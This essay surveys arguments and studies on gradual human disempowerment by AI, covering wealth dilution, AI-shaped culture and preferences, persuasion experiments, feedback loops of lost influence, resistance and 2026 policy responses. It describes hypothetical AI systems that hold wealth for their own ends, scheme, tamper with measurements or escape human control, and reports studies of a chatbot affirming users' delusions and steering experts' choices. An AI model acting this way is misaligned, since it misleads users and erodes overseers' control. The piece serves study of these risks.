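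Even investors who buy in capture only part of the gains. Landlords knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus. They knew much less about factories. Suppose a field gives a farmer a surplus of £10 a year, and the landlord takes £9 as rent. If a manufacturer could make £100 on the same site, a landlord who knows only farming might gladly accept £12, leaving the manufacturer with £88. People who invest in AI-run firms may understand the business about as well as that landlord understood manufacturing.

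Millidge argues that even small losses to newcomers compound. If newcomers capture 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners hold half of the economy after 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents have historically captured less than half of new value. If the original owners kept exactly half each time, they would hold less than 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so their share would shrink sooner.

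The industrialists, though, kept their profits for themselves. A reader of a repost of Millidge's essay pointed out that well-aligned AI systems would be more like industrialists who devoted their careers to enriching the aristocracy. If aristocrats had owned most of the capital and most industrialists had worked loyally for them, the aristocrats might never have lost their position. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that act independently of people, but he fears that mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy could produce them anyway. Another reader disagreed about the incentive, arguing that employees who can pursue long-term goals are worth more than those who can't.

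In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict nearly the opposite of Millidge's dilution. They argue that new fortunes displace old ones today partly because founders and early employees keep a large share of a growing firm. Once machines start the firms instead, the machines would themselves be capital that people own and leave to their heirs, so new fortunes would stop displacing old ones. The two forecasts differ mainly on whether AI systems will work for their owners or for themselves, which is a question about alignment and law that can't be answered from the history of the aristocracy.

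The history is also less clear than Millidge suggests. Some readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this average counts only families who kept their titles. They added that nobles made up perhaps 2% of Europe's population in the 18th century, far more than the share who live on inherited land now. Nobody had figures for what happened to a typical aristocratic family.

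### Growing richer while owning less

Suppose people own 95% of the world's wealth and AI systems control the other 5% for their own purposes. Human wealth grows at 8% a year and AI wealth at 12%, both compounding continuously. AI wealth catches up after ln 19 ÷ 0.04, or about 74 years, by the same arithmetic as for firms with and without human oversight. By then human wealth has grown 361-fold. The last column may seem out of place for people this rich because it assumes that the supply of land is fixed and that everyone keeps the same fraction of their wealth in land.

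| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth, as a multiple of the start | Land people can afford, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1 | 100% |
| 50 | 72% | 55 | 76% |
| 74 | 50% | 361 | 53% |
| 100 | 26% | about 3,000 | 27% |
| 150 | 4.5% | about 160,000 | 4.7% |
| 200 | 0.6% | about 9 million | 0.7% |

It would be strange to call the 74th year a catastrophe if wealth bought the same things throughout. Someone who invested $10,000 at the start would have $3.6 million, and Millidge expects people to live much better during such a transition than they do now. But people would be relatively disempowered, and their share of wealth would keep falling below half. If the growth gap were 40 percentage points instead of 4, their share would fall to half in a little over seven years.

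The gap could arise even if AI systems were no better at investing. Suppose everyone earns 12%, but people spend 4% of their wealth each year while AI systems reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows at 8%, as in the table. In that case, people could keep most of the world's wealth at fairly low cost. If they began by spending 4% of their wealth but raised their spending by 6% a year instead of 8%, they would own about 86% of the world's wealth in the long run. If they never raised their spending, they would own about 93%.

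Spending that grows 6% a year doubles about every 12 years, so this would be little sacrifice. But nobody decides how much humanity as a whole saves, and each person who spends a little more reduces the human share by an amount too small to notice. The approach also works only if people earn the same returns as AI systems, which Turner doubted. He asked whether very capable AI systems would manage capital better and so end up owning all of it. Davidson would reply that people can have equally capable AI systems manage their money, which is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applied to investment.

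### Land and energy

The last column of the table shows a much worse outcome for people than the third. After 74 years, people have 361 times their original wealth, but total wealth has grown 686-fold and the price of land has grown with it, so they can afford only about half as much land as before. The same would be true of energy or minerals if nobody could expand the supply.

Even so, absolute disempowerment could be a long way off. If people needed 1% of the land and energy to live well, they could keep outbidding AI systems for that share for about 188 years in this example, or longer if they gave up other things. New technology might increase the supply in the meantime. Millidge thinks people's survival will depend on how fiercely AI systems compete with one another, and on whether they find it easier to expand elsewhere than to fight people or price them out of energy. He estimates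 that building enough infrastructure in space to collect most of the Sun's energy would take centuries at least.

People who already own land would do much better than this average, because owning capital protects people best when what they own is scarce. In the example, land prices rise as fast as total wealth, by 8.2% a year at first and nearly 12% later. A family that kept its land would therefore keep pace with the AI systems, while a family with ordinary investments would fall behind.

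Owning a home would protect most people less than this suggests. Trammell and Patel report that real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but little of a typical house's value comes from the land itself. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which may matter less when few of them have jobs to go to.

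Rich neighbours might also think that people were wasting what they owned. David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that the resources needed to support one "legacy human" might run millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. Keeping the human alive could start to look irresponsible. If AI systems or their human allies took that view, they would have a moral as well as a financial argument for seizing property, and they might worry less about the precedent.

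### Who gets to invest

Jan Kulveit, replying to Davidson, summed up the case for capital as "everyone owns index funds" and "state taxes AIs". He cited Millidge on the problems with index funds and added that both plans depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson answered that AI systems could do better than index funds by investing on people's behalf, as venture capital firms do for their clients. He thought this would fail only if the systems were badly misaligned.

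Duvenaud then pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. He suspected that this was mostly an unintended effect of laws meant to protect small investors and of rules that discourage companies from listing their shares. Another reader objected that such rules would shut out AI investors at least as firmly as human ones. Davidson agreed, and concluded that the rules would concentrate wealth among the people who were allowed to invest. Duvenaud worried about the few AI systems inside the successful companies, which could copy themselves and expand quickly.

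The barrier no longer applies to Anthropic, whose shares anyone could buy from 19 November 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO on record* (2026). Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors. Index funds and pension plans should give many more people a stake over time. But the $81.3 billion raised, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), was only about 5% of the company's value, and founders, employees and private investors had already collected the gains from its growth into a trillion-dollar company.

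The new shareholders also have almost no say in how Anthropic is run. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, explains that the seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. According to the prospectus, ordinary shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google own non-voting shares.

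Anthropic chose this structure to protect its stated mission from pressure for profit, and humans still control the company. But the structure supports Millidge's last argument, that owners have little power over the managers who run a company from day to day and know far more about it. He expects AI managers to widen this gap, so people could lose control of the economy well before they stopped owning most of it. Shareholders could sell their shares in one automated firm and buy shares in another, but AI managers would still make the decisions.

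### Losing savings without a wage

Davidson also asked why the state's protection of property would matter more than it does now, since people already depend on it completely. Duvenaud answered that wages limit the damage, because a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

Suppose one person earns $50,000 a year and has $100,000 in savings, while another has no job and lives on $50,000 a year from investments worth $1 million. The second person is richer. But if a government or a thief takes everything they both own, the first loses two years' pay and can start saving again, while the second has no income and no way to rebuild. In an economy without human wages, everyone would be in the second person's position, and if the law failed to protect their property even once, the loss could be permanent.

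This weakens the comparison with pensioners more than any difference in intelligence does, and it makes the growth figures less comforting. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone seized all human property, people would have slightly less than an even chance of keeping their wealth through the 74 years in the example.

### Who owns capital now

People as a group own nearly all capital today, but many individuals own none, so a 361-fold increase in their holdings would still leave them with none. Trammell and Patel measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

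If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the real figure to go much higher, because richer people own more of the firms that would benefit from AI and tend to save more and earn better returns. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and most people can't invest in them.

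In the past, wealth inequality partly corrected itself. As the rich built up capital, each extra machine became less useful without workers to run it, so returns fell and wages rose. Machines that can run themselves would end that correction, and eventually almost everything would belong to whichever wealthy families were most willing to put off spending. Poor countries would suffer too. They have mostly caught up by bringing in equipment that makes their workers more productive, which would no longer work if nobody needed the workers.

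Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or on income from it, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both this and the claim that labour's share will fall to zero. He notes that the argument combines several separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax on capital and whether countries can coordinate. Coordination may be the hardest in practice, since a country that refused to join could attract the world's capital.

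Davidson suggests spreading ownership instead of taxing the owners forever. A government would tax AI once to give everyone a sum of money, legally require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. Their income then wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year. The sums would have to be very large. Sharing all of Anthropic equally among eight billion people would give each about $190 of stock, a tiny fraction of what Norway's oil fund holds for each citizen.

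His rule would protect people's income better than their relative economic position. If they spent all the interest, their capital would not grow, and in an economy growing at 8% a year they would lose about 91% of their share of the world's wealth within 30 years. If rents rose as fast as the economy, renting a home would cost eleven times as much by then, while their income stayed the same. To keep up, they would have to reinvest most of the interest, which people with no other income could afford only if the original sum was very large.

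## How AI could shape what people believe and want

Even if people keep their votes and wealth, how they use them depends on their beliefs and desires. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could change these too. Culture, by which they mean beliefs, values and customs as well as art and media, has served people fairly well partly because it couldn't exist without people.

### Why ruinous ideas used to die out

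Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Ideas compete, and those that people remember and repeat become more common. Some spread because they are useful, like a recipe or the use of money. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting people's weaknesses or forcing them to take part. Both kinds need human hosts. A belief that ruined its believers also weakened their community, and it usually disappeared when that community lost out to healthier rivals. Beliefs could still do terrible harm within this limit.

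Suppose a doctrine ruins 10% of its followers each year, while the followers convert enough people to replace 8%. The movement shrinks by 2% a year and halves in about 34 years. If AI systems also recruit 1,000 people a year, however few followers are left, the movement settles at 50,000 followers instead of dying out, and the doctrine ruins 5,000 of them every year.

AI systems may come to create ideas, pass them on and choose which ones people see. Ideas that are easy for machines to process, or that benefit machines, would then have an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text ended up in later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then bring out much the same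 character in a model from Meta. Sydney did little harm, but it is an example of an idea that spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

Machines could also invent and test ideas much faster than people. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and they might have far less time to learn about the next danger.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which human culture flourishes but has little influence. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but remain marginal in the states where they live. In the worse outcome, people see the world almost entirely through AI systems and become a resource in cultural battles they can't understand.

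Hanson thinks the old limit had already weakened a great deal before AI. Because of wealth and peace, cultures now rarely die, so customs can change whether or not they help people survive. He calls this cultural drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that people who don't want capitalism to control more of human life will let it control much of the world of AIs, where it could drive cultural evolution strongly enough to end the drift. This would bring selection back, but it would favour whatever makes AI businesses succeed, which may not help people.

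### When wants are no longer given

Most economic models take people's preferences as given and measure how well the economy satisfies them. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit objected that preferences come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture decides much of what consumers want.

Suppose a subscription costs $30 a month and someone thinks it is worth only $20. Their AI assistant convinces them that it is worth $50, so they subscribe. A standard calculation records a gain of $20 a month, but by their earlier preferences they lose $10. Sales figures can't show which answer is right, and the customer now sincerely wants the subscription. Advertising already raises this problem, but it becomes much larger if AI systems shape most of what people read, watch and discuss. It also weakens the protection that loyal AI offers, because a system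 can faithfully carry out wishes that it helped to create.

A change in what people want isn't necessarily harmful. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. They think it is still possible to judge whether a culture is good for the people in it, but anyone who objects to AI's influence has to say why it is worse than the influence of parents, priests or television. Their answer is that these earlier influences all depended on human beings.

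AI can also change what people do without changing their beliefs much. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their own finances with an AI assistant. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The advice left their uncertainty and their understanding of economics much as before, but it changed how their expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Economists usually try to predict spending from such beliefs, together with preferences.

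### Money, ownership and the best writers

Davidson accepts that culture used to be confined to ideas that kept people productive, and that this constraint will disappear. But he expects people to stay in control of culture as long as they have much more money than AI systems do. AI may produce nearly everything people watch and read, but producers would still have to please human customers. People who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Davidson doubts that many people would adopt an ideology in favour of human extinction, because people have strong instincts against dying.

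Kulveit answered that great wealth doesn't protect people from harmful ideas. His example was Elon Musk, the world's richest person. Kulveit thought that Musk often held ideas that were bad for him. He also thought that anonymous Twitter accounts run from India and Pakistan had influenced Musk's opinions, even though Musk was more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Musk has expressed a similar worry about AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which he predicted that extremely persuasive AI would overwhelm many people and added, "I might be one of them".

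Davidson replied that the ideas Kulveit had in mind had mostly reduced Musk's influence, and that culture would select against anything that really disabled him, such as constant phone use. This is a good answer for ideas that make people ineffective, but it doesn't cover ideas that leave people rich and capable while changing what they use their money for.

Davidson also expects people to own the AI systems that produce culture, and so to control what they make. Duvenaud asked why, in that case, people already produce clickbait. Many owners would just want money, and they might hold shares in companies that compete to produce whatever gets the most clicks. Such a company could be fully under human control and still have no reason to protect its audience.

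One of Davidson's readers had a more original reason for optimism, which was that AI could make writing talent plentiful. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to the court, because talent was scarce and he was far wittier than any writer who flattered the aristocracy. If 1% of all spending on AI-written content were enough to buy writing about as engaging as possible, the groups that spent the other 99% could hardly do better, and readers would choose the message they liked more.

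The strength of this argument depends on how quickly extra spending stops helping. Suppose a group spending x achieves x ÷ (x + k) of the greatest possible engagement, where k is the spending needed to reach half of it. If k is 0.1, a group that spends 1 reaches 91% and a group that spends 99 reaches 99.9%, so the richer group gains very little from its extra spending. If k is 10, the two groups reach 9% and 91%.

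Money also buys reach. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. If one side outspent the other 99 to 1 and a social media feed showed posts in proportion to spending, a reader would see the poorer side in one of every hundred posts, however well written its posts were. The argument works better where people choose for themselves what to read.

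The same reader hoped that in a free contest of ideas, AI writers would persuade people to give up power only if that was the right choice. Experiments give this hope limited support. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued for or against it. The models could both raise and lower belief, and arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. People who had heard the case for the conspiracy also reported more trust in AI afterwards. However, later corrections undid the increase in belief, and an instruction to use only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies. The companies that supply AI may therefore have more influence over which side wins than the people who pay for the messages.

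### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI models moved opinion about 13 points more than the control conversation did, a much larger effect than any group of human persuaders had.

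| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Many returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, but their results didn't improve significantly.

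The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

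The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had raised money professionally increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect had almost vanished. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported an earlier experiment in which 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

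These participants had agreed to a conversation that lasted about 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic kind of influence. They divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

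Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Evidence from the 2026 American midterm elections supports this conclusion. Tadepalli cites a campaign whose AI chatbots texted voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. Even if every voter who replied had moved by 12.9 points, the average opinion of everyone contacted would have moved by about 0.2 points.

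But the covert chatbot argued about one policy for eight weeks, and people may use the same assistant for many years. If an assistant moved opinion by another point every eight weeks and none of the effect faded, the total shift after two years would be 13 points. The follow-up results suggest that much of it would fade, but they come from people who had only a few conversations, and nobody has yet measured the effect of constant repetition. These experiments also don't show whether AI can change people's deeper values as easily as their opinion of a policy.

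### When people ask for guidance

People often ask an AI system to judge their own beliefs and decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often this could go wrong, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations and rate three risks: that the user would come away with a distorted picture of reality, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values. The most common severe risk was a distorted picture of reality, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases.

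The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was persecuting them, or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Claude rarely invented the false belief, but more often agreed with something the user already suspected, and the user built on that agreement.

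These figures mostly measure risk rather than harm. The researchers found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But nobody knows how often friends, horoscopes or internet forums would have had the same effect. The AI ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

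In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, which is the finding that matters most for Davidson's argument. These risky conversations also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers don't know why. If developers train models to win approval, and customers approve of flattery, people with money could pay for AI that serves them badly. Customers may still learn from the results, as Davidson expects, because a thumbs-up records only how someone felt at the time.

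Experts can also be influenced without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four steps, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable methods the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's method 86% of the time. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

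### From individuals to societies

Both methods were reasonable, so no specialist made a mistake by following the agent, but the effect on a whole profession could still be large. The experiment used coin flips to decide which way each person was pushed, whereas in ordinary use everyone who relies on the same model is likely to be pushed the same way. If specialists in a field would have split evenly between the two methods on their own, a shared model could lead 86% of them to choose the same one. The field would appear to have reached a consensus without any new evidence. Rival models that favoured different methods would preserve some of the disagreement.

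Persuasion experiments can't detect society-wide shifts in opinion well, because they compare people who live in the same society. Suppose AI shifts opinion by ten points through newspapers, teachers and friends, and a person's own chatbot adds one more. People with the persuasive chatbot move by eleven points and the control group moves by ten, so the measured effect is only one point. Results from individuals may also overstate the effect on a society, since people can warn their friends about bad advice.

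The mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* is even harder to test, because it depends on which ideas survive over generations. Researchers would need to know whether ruinous beliefs last longer once AI helps spread them, and few societies are likely to go without AI long enough to provide a comparison.

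## Whether people would notice and change course

A slow transition gives people time to notice that they are losing influence and respond. Hanson expects them to use that time, as they have with earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues think people may notice and still fail to stop the loss, because losing influence in one part of society makes it harder to defend their influence in others.

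### How losses could spread

Suppose workers start losing their jobs to AI and ask the government to protect them. The companies that profit from replacing them have a reason to oppose this, and they can use those profits to lobby officials and try to win over the public. If they block the protections, they automate further and have even more to spend.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that politics and culture strengthen this loop, because citizens find it harder to organise against a government that needs them less and has more influence over what they believe. People normally use one part of society to correct another, for example by passing a law to restrain an industry, but this works less well if all the parts are failing them at once.

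Whether such a loop stops by itself depends on its strength. Suppose some change takes one percentage point of influence from ordinary people, and every point they lose leads to a further loss of g points in the next round. The total loss is 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − g) if g is below 1. At g = 0.5 people lose two points in total, and at 0.9 they lose ten. At 1.1 each loss is bigger than the one before, and after 26 rounds they have no influence left. Nobody has measured g for a real society, but Kulveit and colleagues argue, in effect, that AI will raise it.

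### Resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe a society that slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. People have repeatedly organised against disruptive technologies. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI, protesters went on hunger strike, and others tried to spoil the data that companies use to train models. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

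People may also resist before AI has affected them much, because they act on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of superhuman AI become strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern it. If a prediction of disempowerment were widely believed, people could respond in ways that prevent it from coming true.

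In the model above, suppose that for every point people lose, resistance prevents 0.3 points of the next round's loss. A loop with g = 1.1 then has a net strength of 0.8, and people lose five points instead of everything. But resistance depends on the influence people still have. If strikes no longer hurt anyone and resistance prevents only 0.05 points, people still lose everything, after 37 rounds instead of 26. An early revolt would therefore be much more effective than a late one, and Jedlička accepts that a gradual decline might continue for a long time before a revolution interrupts it, seemingly without warning.

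People have resisted in the past, but the history does not show that they usually win. Jedlička writes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also expects some people to side with AI, including employees of AI companies and people attached to AI companions. AI's supporters and opponents could fight each other without restoring anyone's influence.

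His point about differences between countries is more encouraging. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control of its economy, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. People would lose influence worldwide only if they lost it under all of these systems. A country that kept people in important jobs would preserve skills that others might need later, provided it could withstand competition from countries that didn't.

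### What owners and voters would have to know

When Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper online, one critic listed three conditions under which people would stay informed and able to act:

1. AI systems don't tell serious lies or tamper with measurements, as long as their makers try to prevent it.
2. No powerful society gives very productive AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
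3. No conflict becomes so bitter that a war which could destroy humanity seems worth fighting.

Shareholders and politicians would then know what AI-run companies were doing, and shareholders could give the systems different work. If everyone was starving while the economy built gold statues in honour of AI, the critic asked, what would stop a candidate from winning an election by promising to end it? The critic wasn't certain that the conditions would hold, and put the chance of AI that schemes against people at about 20%. But if any condition failed, the result could be catastrophic even without a gradual process, so the critic preferred to work on the conditions directly.

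One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this but still expected people to lose out. Companies already do a lot of harm without lying, just by pursuing a target ruthlessly. Shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing, and many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. An executive who ended a harmful practice would also leave rivals free to continue it.

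The author expected the second condition to fail first, in practice if not in law, as people gave AI systems more decisions to make. The critic also worried about this condition, but because people who have relationships with AI systems might come to support strong rights for them, especially if AI progresses slowly enough for such relationships to become common.

In the gold statues case, people would notice the problem because a famine is obvious. Relative disempowerment might never produce an event that obvious. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not people keep any essential work, so voters watching the economy would have no reason for alarm.

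Another critic, like Shulman and Davidson, expected AI advisers to warn people before they lost their power. A different reader doubted that advice would help people who don't want it. As president of Venezuela, Hugo Chávez imposed price controls, though he could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him the controls would do harm. The reader also doubted that an AI adviser would have stopped American officials from obstructing Covid testing early in the pandemic, because junior officials would have asked it about the standard procedure and senior ones would have asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them.

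These examples count more against governments than against owners. A shareholder who ignores good advice loses money, while an official's mistakes mostly hurt other people.

### Who gives way

Leaders who see the danger also have to agree on what to do. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company expects the others to race whatever it does, and thinks it may be safer than they are, so it races too. An enforceable agreement would help, because the companies might all prefer to slow down together.

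Two sides find it harder to agree when one has to give up more than the other. Suppose two governments are deciding whether to limit the automation of their armed forces. If both do, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other, now stronger, gets 4. If neither does, they both lose control and get 0. Each would rather give way than lose control, but would prefer the other to give way.

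If the two governments can't make binding promises and neither has an advantage, game theory's standard prediction is that each holds out a third of the time. They lose control when both hold out, which happens in one confrontation out of nine. Over ten confrontations, the chance of losing control at least once is 69%, even though both governments understand the danger perfectly throughout. Talks and inspections would lower the risk, and Jones points to international agreements on nuclear weapons as a model.

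Governments may also focus on the wrong harms. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future government that relies on advanced AI to sort information and distribute resources. The AI promotes whatever attracts attention, so officials move from one emergency to the next, and each emergency takes money and experts away from prevention. Human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, so officials hand more decisions to AI, until nobody has the skill or standing to question those decisions. The AI systems still pursue the values people gave them decades earlier.

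In Sahoo's simulations, people lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. With common remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years but still happens. These figures depend on an assumption about how strongly each loss leads to the next, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

Sahoo would give prevention its own budget, which only a supermajority could change, and would require people to deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI would be faster. Democracies can sometimes protect long-term work from short-term pressure, as they do with independent central banks.

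### What people did in 2026

Many people noticed risks from AI in 2026, but most were responding to the possibility of sudden danger. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Slower AI research would also give people more time to respond to a gradual loss of influence, though they might not use it for that.

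In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay. But smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Even if the delay makes the model safer, the model can still replace as many workers.

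The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September, has a similar focus. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors may find poor security or careless testing, but they are unlikely to fail a company because its customers employ fewer people.

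The 2026 US midterm elections came closest to a response to slow disempowerment. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. Strong AI laws became much more likely, although they would still need Trump's signature.

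Candidates mostly talked about the visible, short-term harms that Sahoo expects politicians to focus on, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments listen to people partly because they need people's work, voters who defend their jobs are also defending their influence. The industry also didn't get the election result it wanted despite its spending, which is some reason to doubt that money already dominates politics.

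Britain's proposal has the broadest aim. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Oversight rules could directly address slow disempowerment if they prevented people from simply approving whatever an AI system recommended. But Burnham said he feared a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, which is closer to the older worry about sudden takeover.

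### Acting early or waiting

Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, argues that much of the work on controlling AI comes too early. He gives the example of an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars. If it stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage, but owners and governments already know how to guard against managers and generals who stop obeying. Waiting also has a financial advantage, because money invested now will pay for more work later.

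Hanson also considers the fear that society might drift away from the habits and institutions that keep it stable. He compares this to fears about immigration, social media and gay marriage, and says that people who worry about such drift should try to slow change in general. Kulveit and colleagues have a good answer. After immigration or a change in customs, institutions still depend on people who work, pay taxes and can refuse orders, but AI could end that dependence.

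Critics want to act early because some losses may be permanent. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the point when people die from the earlier point when they can no longer realistically prevent it. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who thought extinction was 10 to 20 years away but irrecoverable loss of control could happen within one to five. Mowshowitz thought it possible, though not likely, that the earlier point had already passed with the release of DeepSeek's r1, a Chinese model that anyone could download.

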